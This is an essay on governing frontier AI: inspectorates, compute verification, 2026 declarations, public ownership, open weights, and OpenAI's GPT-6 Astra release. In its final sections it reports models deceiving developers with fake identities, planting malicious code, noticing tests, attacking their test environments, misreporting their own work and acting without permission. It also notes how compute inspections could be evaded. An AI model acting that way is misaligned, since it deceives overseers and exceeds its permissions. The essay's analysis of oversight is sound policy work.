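Altman said of the last, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He seemed to prefer the inspectorate. But he complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI, that almost none were workable, and that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals, Inc. Russia reports. OpenAI's leaders planned to decide within a year which approach to support.

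OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also working on a milder option, a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae reports that the companies hoped to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, and that Meta and Nvidia opposed it because they thought it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors. This concern is reasonable for any standards body founded by companies that must meet its standards.

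OpenAI's published proposals have given outsiders less power over time. The 2023 authority could restrict a deployment, the July forum's main power would be to withhold access, and the September standards would bind a company only where a government adopted them. The October inspectorate would reverse this trend because it could audit systems before release, but Altman described it in a private meeting and OpenAI has not committed to it. The limits on superintelligence that he and Brockman proposed in November would greatly restrict developers if enforced. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman left enforcement and the role of governments open.

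The later proposals are more practical in some ways. OpenAI had no existing organisations to build on in 2023, but in September 2026 it could list ten countries with suitable institutes. Governments may also accept weak standards first and strengthen them later. This argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had said under what conditions it would support binding inspections. The company asked for the strongest international powers when they were furthest from affecting its own products.

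None of the proposals gives a voting rule for the body's members, although the May 2023 post says the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight".

### What inspectors could check

An inspectorate can enforce a limit only if it can detect violations. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking compute and energy could make the international authority it proposed workable. This is the most promising place to start, because large training runs need physical resources that are hard to hide.

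Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. An agency could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. It would have more trouble tracking smuggled chips and those that companies have already sold.

Power use is another clue. The number of chips a training run needs is roughly

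> chips = total calculations ÷ (useful calculations per chip per second × seconds)

A training run of 10²⁶ calculations over 90 days would need about 32,000 chips if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, more than 35,000 American homes use. Grid records and satellite images could reveal a site like that. A run of 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold, would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which is less power than many ordinary data centres use.

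An agency could also check a training run that a developer has declared. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the training data. Inspectors would repeat only a randomly chosen stretch of the run on their own chips and see whether they got nearly the same result. To do this, they would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

Chip counts and electricity use do not show what a computer is doing. A data centre that serves millions of customers can look much like one that trains a new model, and a developer could split a training run between several sites. Compute limits also become less useful as methods improve. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years.

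Unlike uranium, a finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a cheap one-terabyte drive. Inspectors could correctly count the chips in a building and still miss the theft of a model from it.

Capability is harder to verify than size. Perplexity, the text-prediction score on which OpenAI mainly wants to base its limits, is an example:

> perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

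Here n is the number of pieces in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower score is better, but the score also depends on how the text is cut into pieces, which varies between companies. For example, if two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1 in 100, the one that treats it as a single piece has a perplexity of 100 on that word. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, even though its prediction was no better.

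An agency could make perplexity scores comparable by choosing the text and scoring every model per character. It would also have to keep the text secret, or developers could train on it. Even then, perplexity would miss some improvements. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also came from its internal code, so outsiders could not verify them.

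An inspector would find it even harder to measure how much of a company's research AI does on its own, which is the first thing OpenAI's September standards would cover. The evidence is in internal messages, code and records of how employees spend their time. A company could describe the same project as human research with AI help or as AI research under human supervision. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic may show whether outsiders can judge this fairly, but a government inspector from a rival country would be much less welcome.

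For now, an international agency could probably police a rule requiring developers to declare every training run above 10²⁶ calculations. Most people want something closer to a ban on building systems that people cannot control, which the agency could not reliably police.

### Talks and declarations in 2026

On 21 September, the same day OpenAI published its standards paper, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards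 and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. It also does not call for a slowdown or halt, as SBS News' *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* points out. Still, the governments asked for mandatory testing, which goes further than the standards OpenAI published that day.

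The two organisers differed on where to put the institution. Stubb preferred a new agency like the IAEA within the UN system, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it just because it belonged to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the issue because they are smaller and more focused. A smaller group might well agree sooner, but most countries without frontier developers would again be excluded.

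The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the call. On the same day, he welcomed the UN scientific panel's brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, and encouraged experts from frontier labs to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The United States does not support the panel, and voted against its members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

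France organised a declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, though other reports put the number at seven. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

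The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration had no means of enforcement. Still, companies rarely promise foreign governments that they will build a way to shut their models down. Nobody could make them use it, but the other signatories could embarrass a company that refused. Britain joined the meeting, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

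The AI safety institutes do more of the practical work. Members of their international network, formed in 2024, compare methods for testing models. OpenAI wants to build on the institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not on that list. Most institutes can test a model only if its developer lets them, so they are closer to the standards forum than to an inspectorate.

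The talks between the United States and China could matter more than any of these, because the two countries have most of the world's AI compute. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, because the attacked country's government would have someone to ask before it retaliated.

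If the two governments agreed on a limit, they could probably enforce much of it on their own. In the five-member example, A and B together hold 85% of the compute. But fewer than a quarter of the world's people live in the two countries, and only Americans could vote out their leaders over the deal.

### Sovereignty, and the countries left out

Powerful countries object to international control because it would limit what they can do. Inspectors in an American data centre might see military work as well as commercial secrets, and China would have the same worry about its own data centres. Inc. Russia notes that an inspectorate depends on cooperation from the countries that build frontier models, including China. OpenAI's September paper avoids the problem by leaving the law to national governments, which makes it easier for them to accept but also to ignore. Japan's prime minister, Sanae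 Takaichi, took a similar position after the Paris meeting, saying that countries could supervise models in different ways.

Sovereignty matters to weaker countries for a different reason. OpenAI's arguments for US leadership are sensible reasons for Americans to want it, but they give people in Brazil or Nigeria less reason to. The company argues that the United States should lead because it is ahead in AI and has influential networks in finance, trade and defence. According to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, it added that failing to lead could weaken existing US and allied networks. OpenAI had also argued in June that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no company could match.

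The US order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June showed the danger of relying on AI that another government can cut off. The European AI Forum, an industry body, demanded an immediate summit on European sovereignty in AI in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026). Its members would benefit from public money for European AI, but they were right that European customers had no way to contest the order. Altman's forum would offer access to countries that follow its rules. That offer would be worth little unless member countries could vote on the rules and the host government gave up the power to cut them off for any reason other than breaking those rules.

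Countries without frontier developers can use foreign systems and accept that another government may restrict access, or use less AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily (Uppsala University, 2026). A memo from the university suggests that mid-sized economies could instead pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. Such a joint laboratory would give its members more bargaining power, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

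Europe may soon have a version of this. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026, which CFG, a European think tank, expected to be the best funded in the world. Only rich countries can easily afford such a project. Poorer countries would gain more from an inspectorate or forum that gave them a vote without requiring them to help pay for a data centre.

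Some critics think the effort is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the US to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right that this would change companies' behaviour sooner. But enforcement would still leave the decisions with the EU and the US, and governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate.

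## Spreading access and ownership

OpenAI also wants to share power by giving everyone access to capable AI, which requires no inspectors or ballots. In *Our principles*, Altman contrasted a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed. Other proposals would spread ownership of AI companies, giving the public a share of the profits and perhaps some votes.

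### The argument from access

OpenAI has not set the argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Everyone gets capable AI.
2. Each person can therefore do more, such as start a business, understand a contract or check an official's figures.
3. Many capable people keep one another, and powerful organisations, in check.
4. So no small group can dominate.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman warned that the likely alternative to empowering individuals was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. People with their own capable AI would be harder to deceive. Competition also gives people some protection, because customers who dislike one developer's prices or rules can try another.

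But most people would rent their AI from a developer, which can change the terms or withdraw the service. A government can also order the developer to cut off access, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Someone who uses AI to keep a developer or its government in check therefore depends on the organisation they are checking. Switching to a competitor helps only if the competitor has a similar model and isn't under the same order.

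People's ability to keep others in check also depends on how capable they are compared with those others. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, included a large exception to broad access. According to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, some systems may need to stay under control for safety, and taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". This is sensible as a safety policy, but it leaves the strongest models with the developers and those they approve, so a citizen with a good model may be unable to check a company that runs a million copies of a better one.

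Altman's view of AI economics suggests that the gap could grow. He wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He added that the value of added intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that each equal addition multiplies the value by more than the last. Together, these claims imply that ten times the resources eventually bring more than ten times the value. Both are rough generalisations, and Altman used them to explain why investment would keep growing. But if they hold, a developer with huge data centres would pull further ahead of its customers even as the customers' AI improved.

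Falling prices, however, widen access. Altman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. Most people would then get today's best capabilities, but later. A three-year delay may not matter much if progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems that do AI research are setting the pace by then, as OpenAI believes they will be within a few years.

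Even very capable people need information and institutions to stop a small group from dominating. A billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), but using it doesn't let them see training runs. If they found out about a dangerous one, they would still need a court, a regulator, an election or a mass boycott to stop it. AI could help them organise, but their opponents could use it too.

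Wide access also makes it easier for individuals to do harm. Altman acknowledged in April that there may be periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The company would presumably decide when to make that trade-off and whose access to reduce.

By August, OpenAI was describing broad access as "only part of the equation". It wrote that technology companies alone should not decide how societies deploy AI and distribute its benefits. This is a better position than arguing for access alone. Access may well be necessary for sharing power, because people without good AI would probably be at a disadvantage in any election or assembly about AI. But sharing power would also require holding the election or assembly.

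### A compute budget and a personal AGI

In *Three Observations*, Altman worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He said OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He also thought that making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect. But an allowance guaranteed by law would give people more power than low prices would, because they could go to court over it, while a company can raise its prices whenever it likes.

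The size of the budget would matter too. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers had 20 million advanced chips and set aside a fifth of them for the world's 8 billion people. Each chip would serve 2,000 people, so everyone would get about 43 seconds of chip time a day. A chip can answer many users at once, so 43 seconds is more useful than it sounds. But the developers would keep the other 16 million chips to train and run whatever they wanted.

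In 2024, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might use their share of compute, resell it or donate it. Resale would give poor people an income, but many would have to sell, and the compute would end up with whoever could pay most for it. A guaranteed compute budget would give the public some of the gains and some control over access. Developers would still decide which models to train and release, how they behave and when to stop.

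Altman and Pachocki did not say whether the "personal AGI" they want everyone to have means an account on OpenAI's computers or a model that the user owns. Users who owned the model could change its behaviour and keep it running against OpenAI's wishes, whereas an account would leave decisions about the AGI with OpenAI, however personalised it was.

They compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The history of rural electricity supports customer control as well as wide access. Private power companies found most farms unprofitable to serve, and only about one American farm in ten had electricity by the mid-1930s. The federal government then began lending money to cooperatives, whose customers owned the power lines and elected the directors.

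OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a "Right to AI", which would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. The Decoder reports that the full paper puts this access on a par with literacy or electricity. American electricity companies generally need a state commission's approval for their household rates, and must follow rules before they cut anyone off. A similar regulator for AI would take decisions about pricing and cutting off access away from the developer. OpenAI's summary mentions affordability and training but no regulator. In August, OpenAI gave a grant to the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, to work out what the right would involve and compare ways of spreading ownership. It expects results in 2027.

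### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies, and usually in other businesses too, on behalf of a country's citizens. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in its April paper, with returns that could go directly to citizens, but left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of a large company's market value, paid in shares. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

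Altman's more recent idea is smaller. The *Financial Times* reported in July that he had suggested each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get about $6 a year from the OpenAI stake. The stake would be worth far more if AI transformed the economy, and people would need the money most in that case.

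Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales and put the shares in a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a seven-person commission that would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

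This is the only one of these fund proposals that clearly aims at decisions about training, release and stopping. However, seven commissioners would hold the power, and a president who opposed slowing AI could pick the seven people on the list who were most likely to agree. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing. It also says critics point out that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, is not allowed to own more than 10% of any listed company.

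Trump's administration seems more interested in financial returns than in voting power. In 2025 it took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). A similar stake in OpenAI would give the public some of the gains but would not change who makes the other five decisions. OpenAI and the administration have discussed a stake since 2025 but had not agreed on terms by June (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*). When *TIME* asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed one.

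A government can also have control with almost no ownership. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* mentions the "golden share" that the U.S. government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025. The share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad, although the Japanese company Nippon Steel owns U.S. Steel. A public body could hold a golden share in an AI developer that lets it veto decisions such as training a model above a certain capability. This would cost taxpayers very little, but the developer would have to agree or a law would have to require it.

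Sharing the income from AI can also conflict with controlling it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government becomes a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". A government that pays its citizens from AI profits would lose money, and perhaps votes, whenever it delayed a model. The Decoder also raises the concern that the government might bail out a failing AI company to protect its investment. A fund that invested across the economy, as OpenAI suggested, would have less reason to favour AI companies, but it would also receive less of their gains.

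### Owning a company without controlling it

Owning most of a company does not always mean controlling it. If the public holds 80 of a company's 100 shares with one vote each, and the founders hold the other 20 with ten votes each, the founders have 200 of the 280 votes.

| | Shares | Votes | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 80 | 80 | 80% | 29% |
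| Founders | 20 | 200 | 20% | 71% |

The public gets four-fifths of the profits, but the founders can outvote it whenever they agree. A public fund with five of the ordinary shares would own 5% of the company but have less than 2% of the votes. If the founders sold half their shares and those became ordinary shares, the founders would still have 100 votes to the public's 90, and would control the company while owning a tenth of it.

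Under a plan like Sanders's, the fund's voting power would also depend on how it got its shares. If it took half of everybody's shares, it would get 40 ordinary shares and 10 founders' shares, which carry exactly half the votes. It could then block any decision that needed a majority, but couldn't pass one alone. If the company instead created 100 new ordinary shares for the fund, the fund would still own half the company but have only 26% of the votes.

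Founders often defend their extra votes as protection against investors who care only about the next few months' profits. But nobody can replace these founders, as with Zuckerberg at Meta, even if they turn out to be less careful than the other shareholders. A public body could also use extra votes. If it held the 20 shares with ten votes each, it would control the company and leave most of the profits to private investors.

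Shareholders also vote on only some decisions. They normally elect directors, and the directors appoint the executives who decide what to train. The public could therefore hold a majority of the votes in an AI company and still not hear about its next model until the company announced it.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which one or more companies build AGI and anyone in the world can buy their shares. Each company's home country regulates it, and can block a dangerous product or stop the company from developing more advanced models. Bostrom also wants stronger boards than most large companies have, and international agreements where governments can reach them.

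He supports the model because it relies on property and company law, which are old, familiar and fairly reliable, while a new world body for AGI would be untested. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company from seizure. China or another rival could buy shares (perhaps up to 20% of the company) and might then feel less need to race or sabotage it. Governments could start now, because several AI developers and their suppliers already sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon do so, and CoinGape reports that Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing.

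One objection is that richer buyers would get more votes. At OpenAI's March valuation, 1% of the company would cost $8.5 billion. Norway's wealth fund could pay that with less than half a percent of its assets. The same sum is well over half of Malawi's annual economic output, though Malawi has more than three times as many people as Norway.

Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence each, and asks what the realistic alternative is. If the United States nationalised AGI, about 96% of the world's population would own none of it. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a share *s* of the world's people own something equally and the rest own none of it, then

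> Gini = 1 − s

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the Gini coefficient for ownership of a nationalised US project is about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nationalisation would be fairer to the world, but his figures probably make his model look fairer than it would be. They assume that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as other companies, but founders and early investors own large parts of most AI developers. They also measure ownership rather than votes. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and would allocate the most powerful class to founders and other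 key parties. In a company with 99 ordinary shares and one share of that class, the one share would carry 91% of the votes. He says that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but the model does not guarantee it.

Most small investors would not cast their own votes. Bostrom notes that three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares investors' reliance on these managers to citizens delegating power to politicians. The comparison is partly right, since savers can move their money, but a saver with $100,000 has a hundred times the influence of one with $1,000.

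Protecting investors is the hardest part of the model to combine with democratic control. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. Those promises would rule out a tax like Sanders's, even if most voters wanted it. Wealthy shareholders with reason to resist seizure would also have reason to resist safety rules that cost them money.

One of Bostrom's suggestions, however, would give other countries real power. Each of several countries would hold a digital key and regularly send a signal to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if they received too few. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut the centres down. Bostrom suggests this to deter the United States from seizing the company. Governments could use the same mechanism to enforce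 an agreed pause, which would give them a share in deciding when to stop.

Otherwise, the model would give investors a share of the gains and a vote in electing directors. The company would still choose its products, customers and prices, within limits set by the host government. People without savings would have to rely on their governments, as they do now.

### Public models and open weights

A government can build its own model instead of buying part of a developer. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its weights and details of its training data. Public institutions made every decision about it, from training to release. But its training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it could not compete with the best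 commercial models of the time.

A public model can still be useful to a country that loses access to a foreign one. But it doesn't give the public any control over private developers, and it gives more power to the government that runs it. A government with its own frontier model and no outside checks might worry its citizens more than a company would.

Publishing a model's weights goes further than public ownership or cheap access in one respect, because the developer can't take the model back. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware decides how the model behaves, who may use it and when to switch it off. The developer still chooses what to train and whether to publish the next model. Few people have the hardware for the largest models, since just holding a trillion-parameter model in memory takes more than a dozen high-end chips. But many companies can run the same model for customers,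 so a user who has a dispute with one company can move to another without changing models.

Supporters value open weights mainly as protection from the developer. The US order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off its models for everyone, but nobody could have switched off downloaded copies on computers in Canada or Kenya. Users can also retrain an open model to remove the developer's restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version that discussed them.

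The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. If criminals use a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can close their accounts and fix the flaw they exploited for everyone. If the weights are open, the developer can publish a safer version, but the criminals can keep the old one. Open weights would also weaken the power of a regulator or citizens' panel to stop a model, because no one could enforce the order on every copy.

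OpenAI has moved towards more openness, with some hesitation. In early 2025, Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). That July he postponed the release of an open-weight model for more safety tests, writing on X that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker by retraining the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI released the original model in August.

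Comparing the model with existing open models was a sensible test, and better than guessing. But if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any developer feeling responsible for it.

In April 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI's old worry about publishing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 model, had been misplaced. Critics of open weights could draw a different lesson. OpenAI could easily correct its excessive caution by publishing the full model after about nine months, but nobody could undo the release of a model that was good at designing viruses. GPT-2 was also far too weak for us to learn much from it about models that can break into real computer systems.

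Developers could compromise by publishing a model's weights after a delay, once software companies had fixed the flaws it could find and outside testers had tried to misuse it. People would then have a model that nobody could take away, though not the newest one. A regulator or a citizens' panel could set the delay for each model. They would have to approve the release before publication, because the weights could not be recalled afterward.

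## How feasible shared governance is compared with control by a few firms

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks. The release is a useful test of company boards, public panels, citizens' assemblies, regulators and international bodies, because each would have had the same 27 days to act.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

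On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and some safety organisations would test the model.

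On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating because Astra had found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, it judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date. The release began two days after the confirmation. Outsiders had known for almost four weeks that Astra might be at the Critical level, but they had only two days' notice of the confirmed rating.

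OpenAI's board had the best chance of stopping the release. Its safety committee could order a halt and ask for every test result, including details too dangerous to publish. But some of the results raised questions that security experts cannot settle alone, such as how much risk of misuse is acceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51). The real chance is probably lower, because OpenAI also monitors conversations and places tighter limits on risky accounts.

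OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A thousand people on an online public-input panel could have said within a few weeks how much of this disruption they would accept in return for more protection, and who should get the strongest version first. They could not have judged the attacks, and OpenAI would have been free to ignore their answers.

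Four weekends fell between the warning and the release. The Belgian citizens' panel needed three, so an assembly could have met in time only if its members had already been chosen. Even then, it would have finished before OpenAI confirmed the rating. It would also have been unsafe to show its members everything, because Astra had used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. Their verdict would have bound OpenAI only if the company or a legislature had promised to follow it.

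The European Commission could have used its brand new enforcement powers to demand documents and restrict Astra within the EU, but 27 days is very little time to build a case that would survive in court. The US Commerce Department could have acted within hours, as it did against Anthropic in June, though on contested legal authority and perhaps again without publishing its evidence.

Britain's AI Security Institute had testers but no power to stop the release. It reported that in simulations Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects, and did such things at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but its customers had not. In the notes to Astra's system card, a public safety report, OpenAI (2026) records that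 it corrected some results and updated some alignment tests on 22 September, also after the release began.

No international inspectorate for AI exists, so the IAEA's record is the closest guide to how fast one could act. In 1993, the agency took less than two months to go from requesting a special inspection in North Korea to reporting the country to the UN Security Council. Iran's secret nuclear sites were exposed in 2002, but the agency didn't report Iran to the Council until 2006, more than three years later. An AI inspectorate could have affected Astra's release only if its inspectors had already been inside OpenAI and could have imposed a temporary hold without waiting for governments to vote.

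But OpenAI chose to release the model on 3 September, and no outside emergency required it to. Its best reason for hurrying was that defenders should find security flaws before attackers do. That is a good argument for giving defenders early access, which OpenAI arranged separately, but a weaker one for selling the model to everyone else. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get only five days. A law requiring, say, 60 days of outside review would do more to make shared governance feasible than any attempt to speed up assemblies.

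### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

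This is good evidence that a company can turn down a product on safety grounds. The company made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models. None of the outside bodies could have decided as quickly or with as much knowledge of the model.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind have even stronger reasons to release what they have. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A system that relies on each company's restraint can fail as soon as one company shows none, so his argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having made a mistake.

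### Rules in advance or decisions case by case

Citizens or legislators could set thresholds in advance, and experts could apply them to particular models, much as a parliament sets safety standards for aircraft without inspecting any planes. The public may then not need to judge each model, which would remove most of the time pressure.

A simple calculation shows how the work could be divided. Suppose a release brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and a harm *H* if it leads to a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. The release is worth it on average if

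> (1 − p) × B > p × H, or in other words p < B/(B + H)

If people consider the catastrophe 999 times as bad as the benefits are good, they should accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. Citizens would choose the ratio, and engineers would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

Engineers would struggle to estimate such a small probability, though. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The previous model tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But good behaviour in all of *n* independent tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model's rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 clean tests. Those tests would also need to resemble real use, but Britain's testers noticed that Astra often seemed aware it was in a simulation.

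Whoever sets a threshold must also decide what counts as proof that it has been reached. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level on 7 August, but confirmed it only on 1 September. A rule that applied once a developer could not exclude a danger would have taken effect 25 days earlier than one that required confirmation.

The choice of test can also decide the outcome. Suppose voters had adopted a rule that each new model must respect its limits at least as well as the one before. The rule would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests. GPT-6 Astra would have passed on OpenAI's tests, where it was the company's most aligned model to date, but it might have failed on the British tests, where it carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors. If the public had written the rule but let the company choose the tests, it would have given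 much of its power back to the company.

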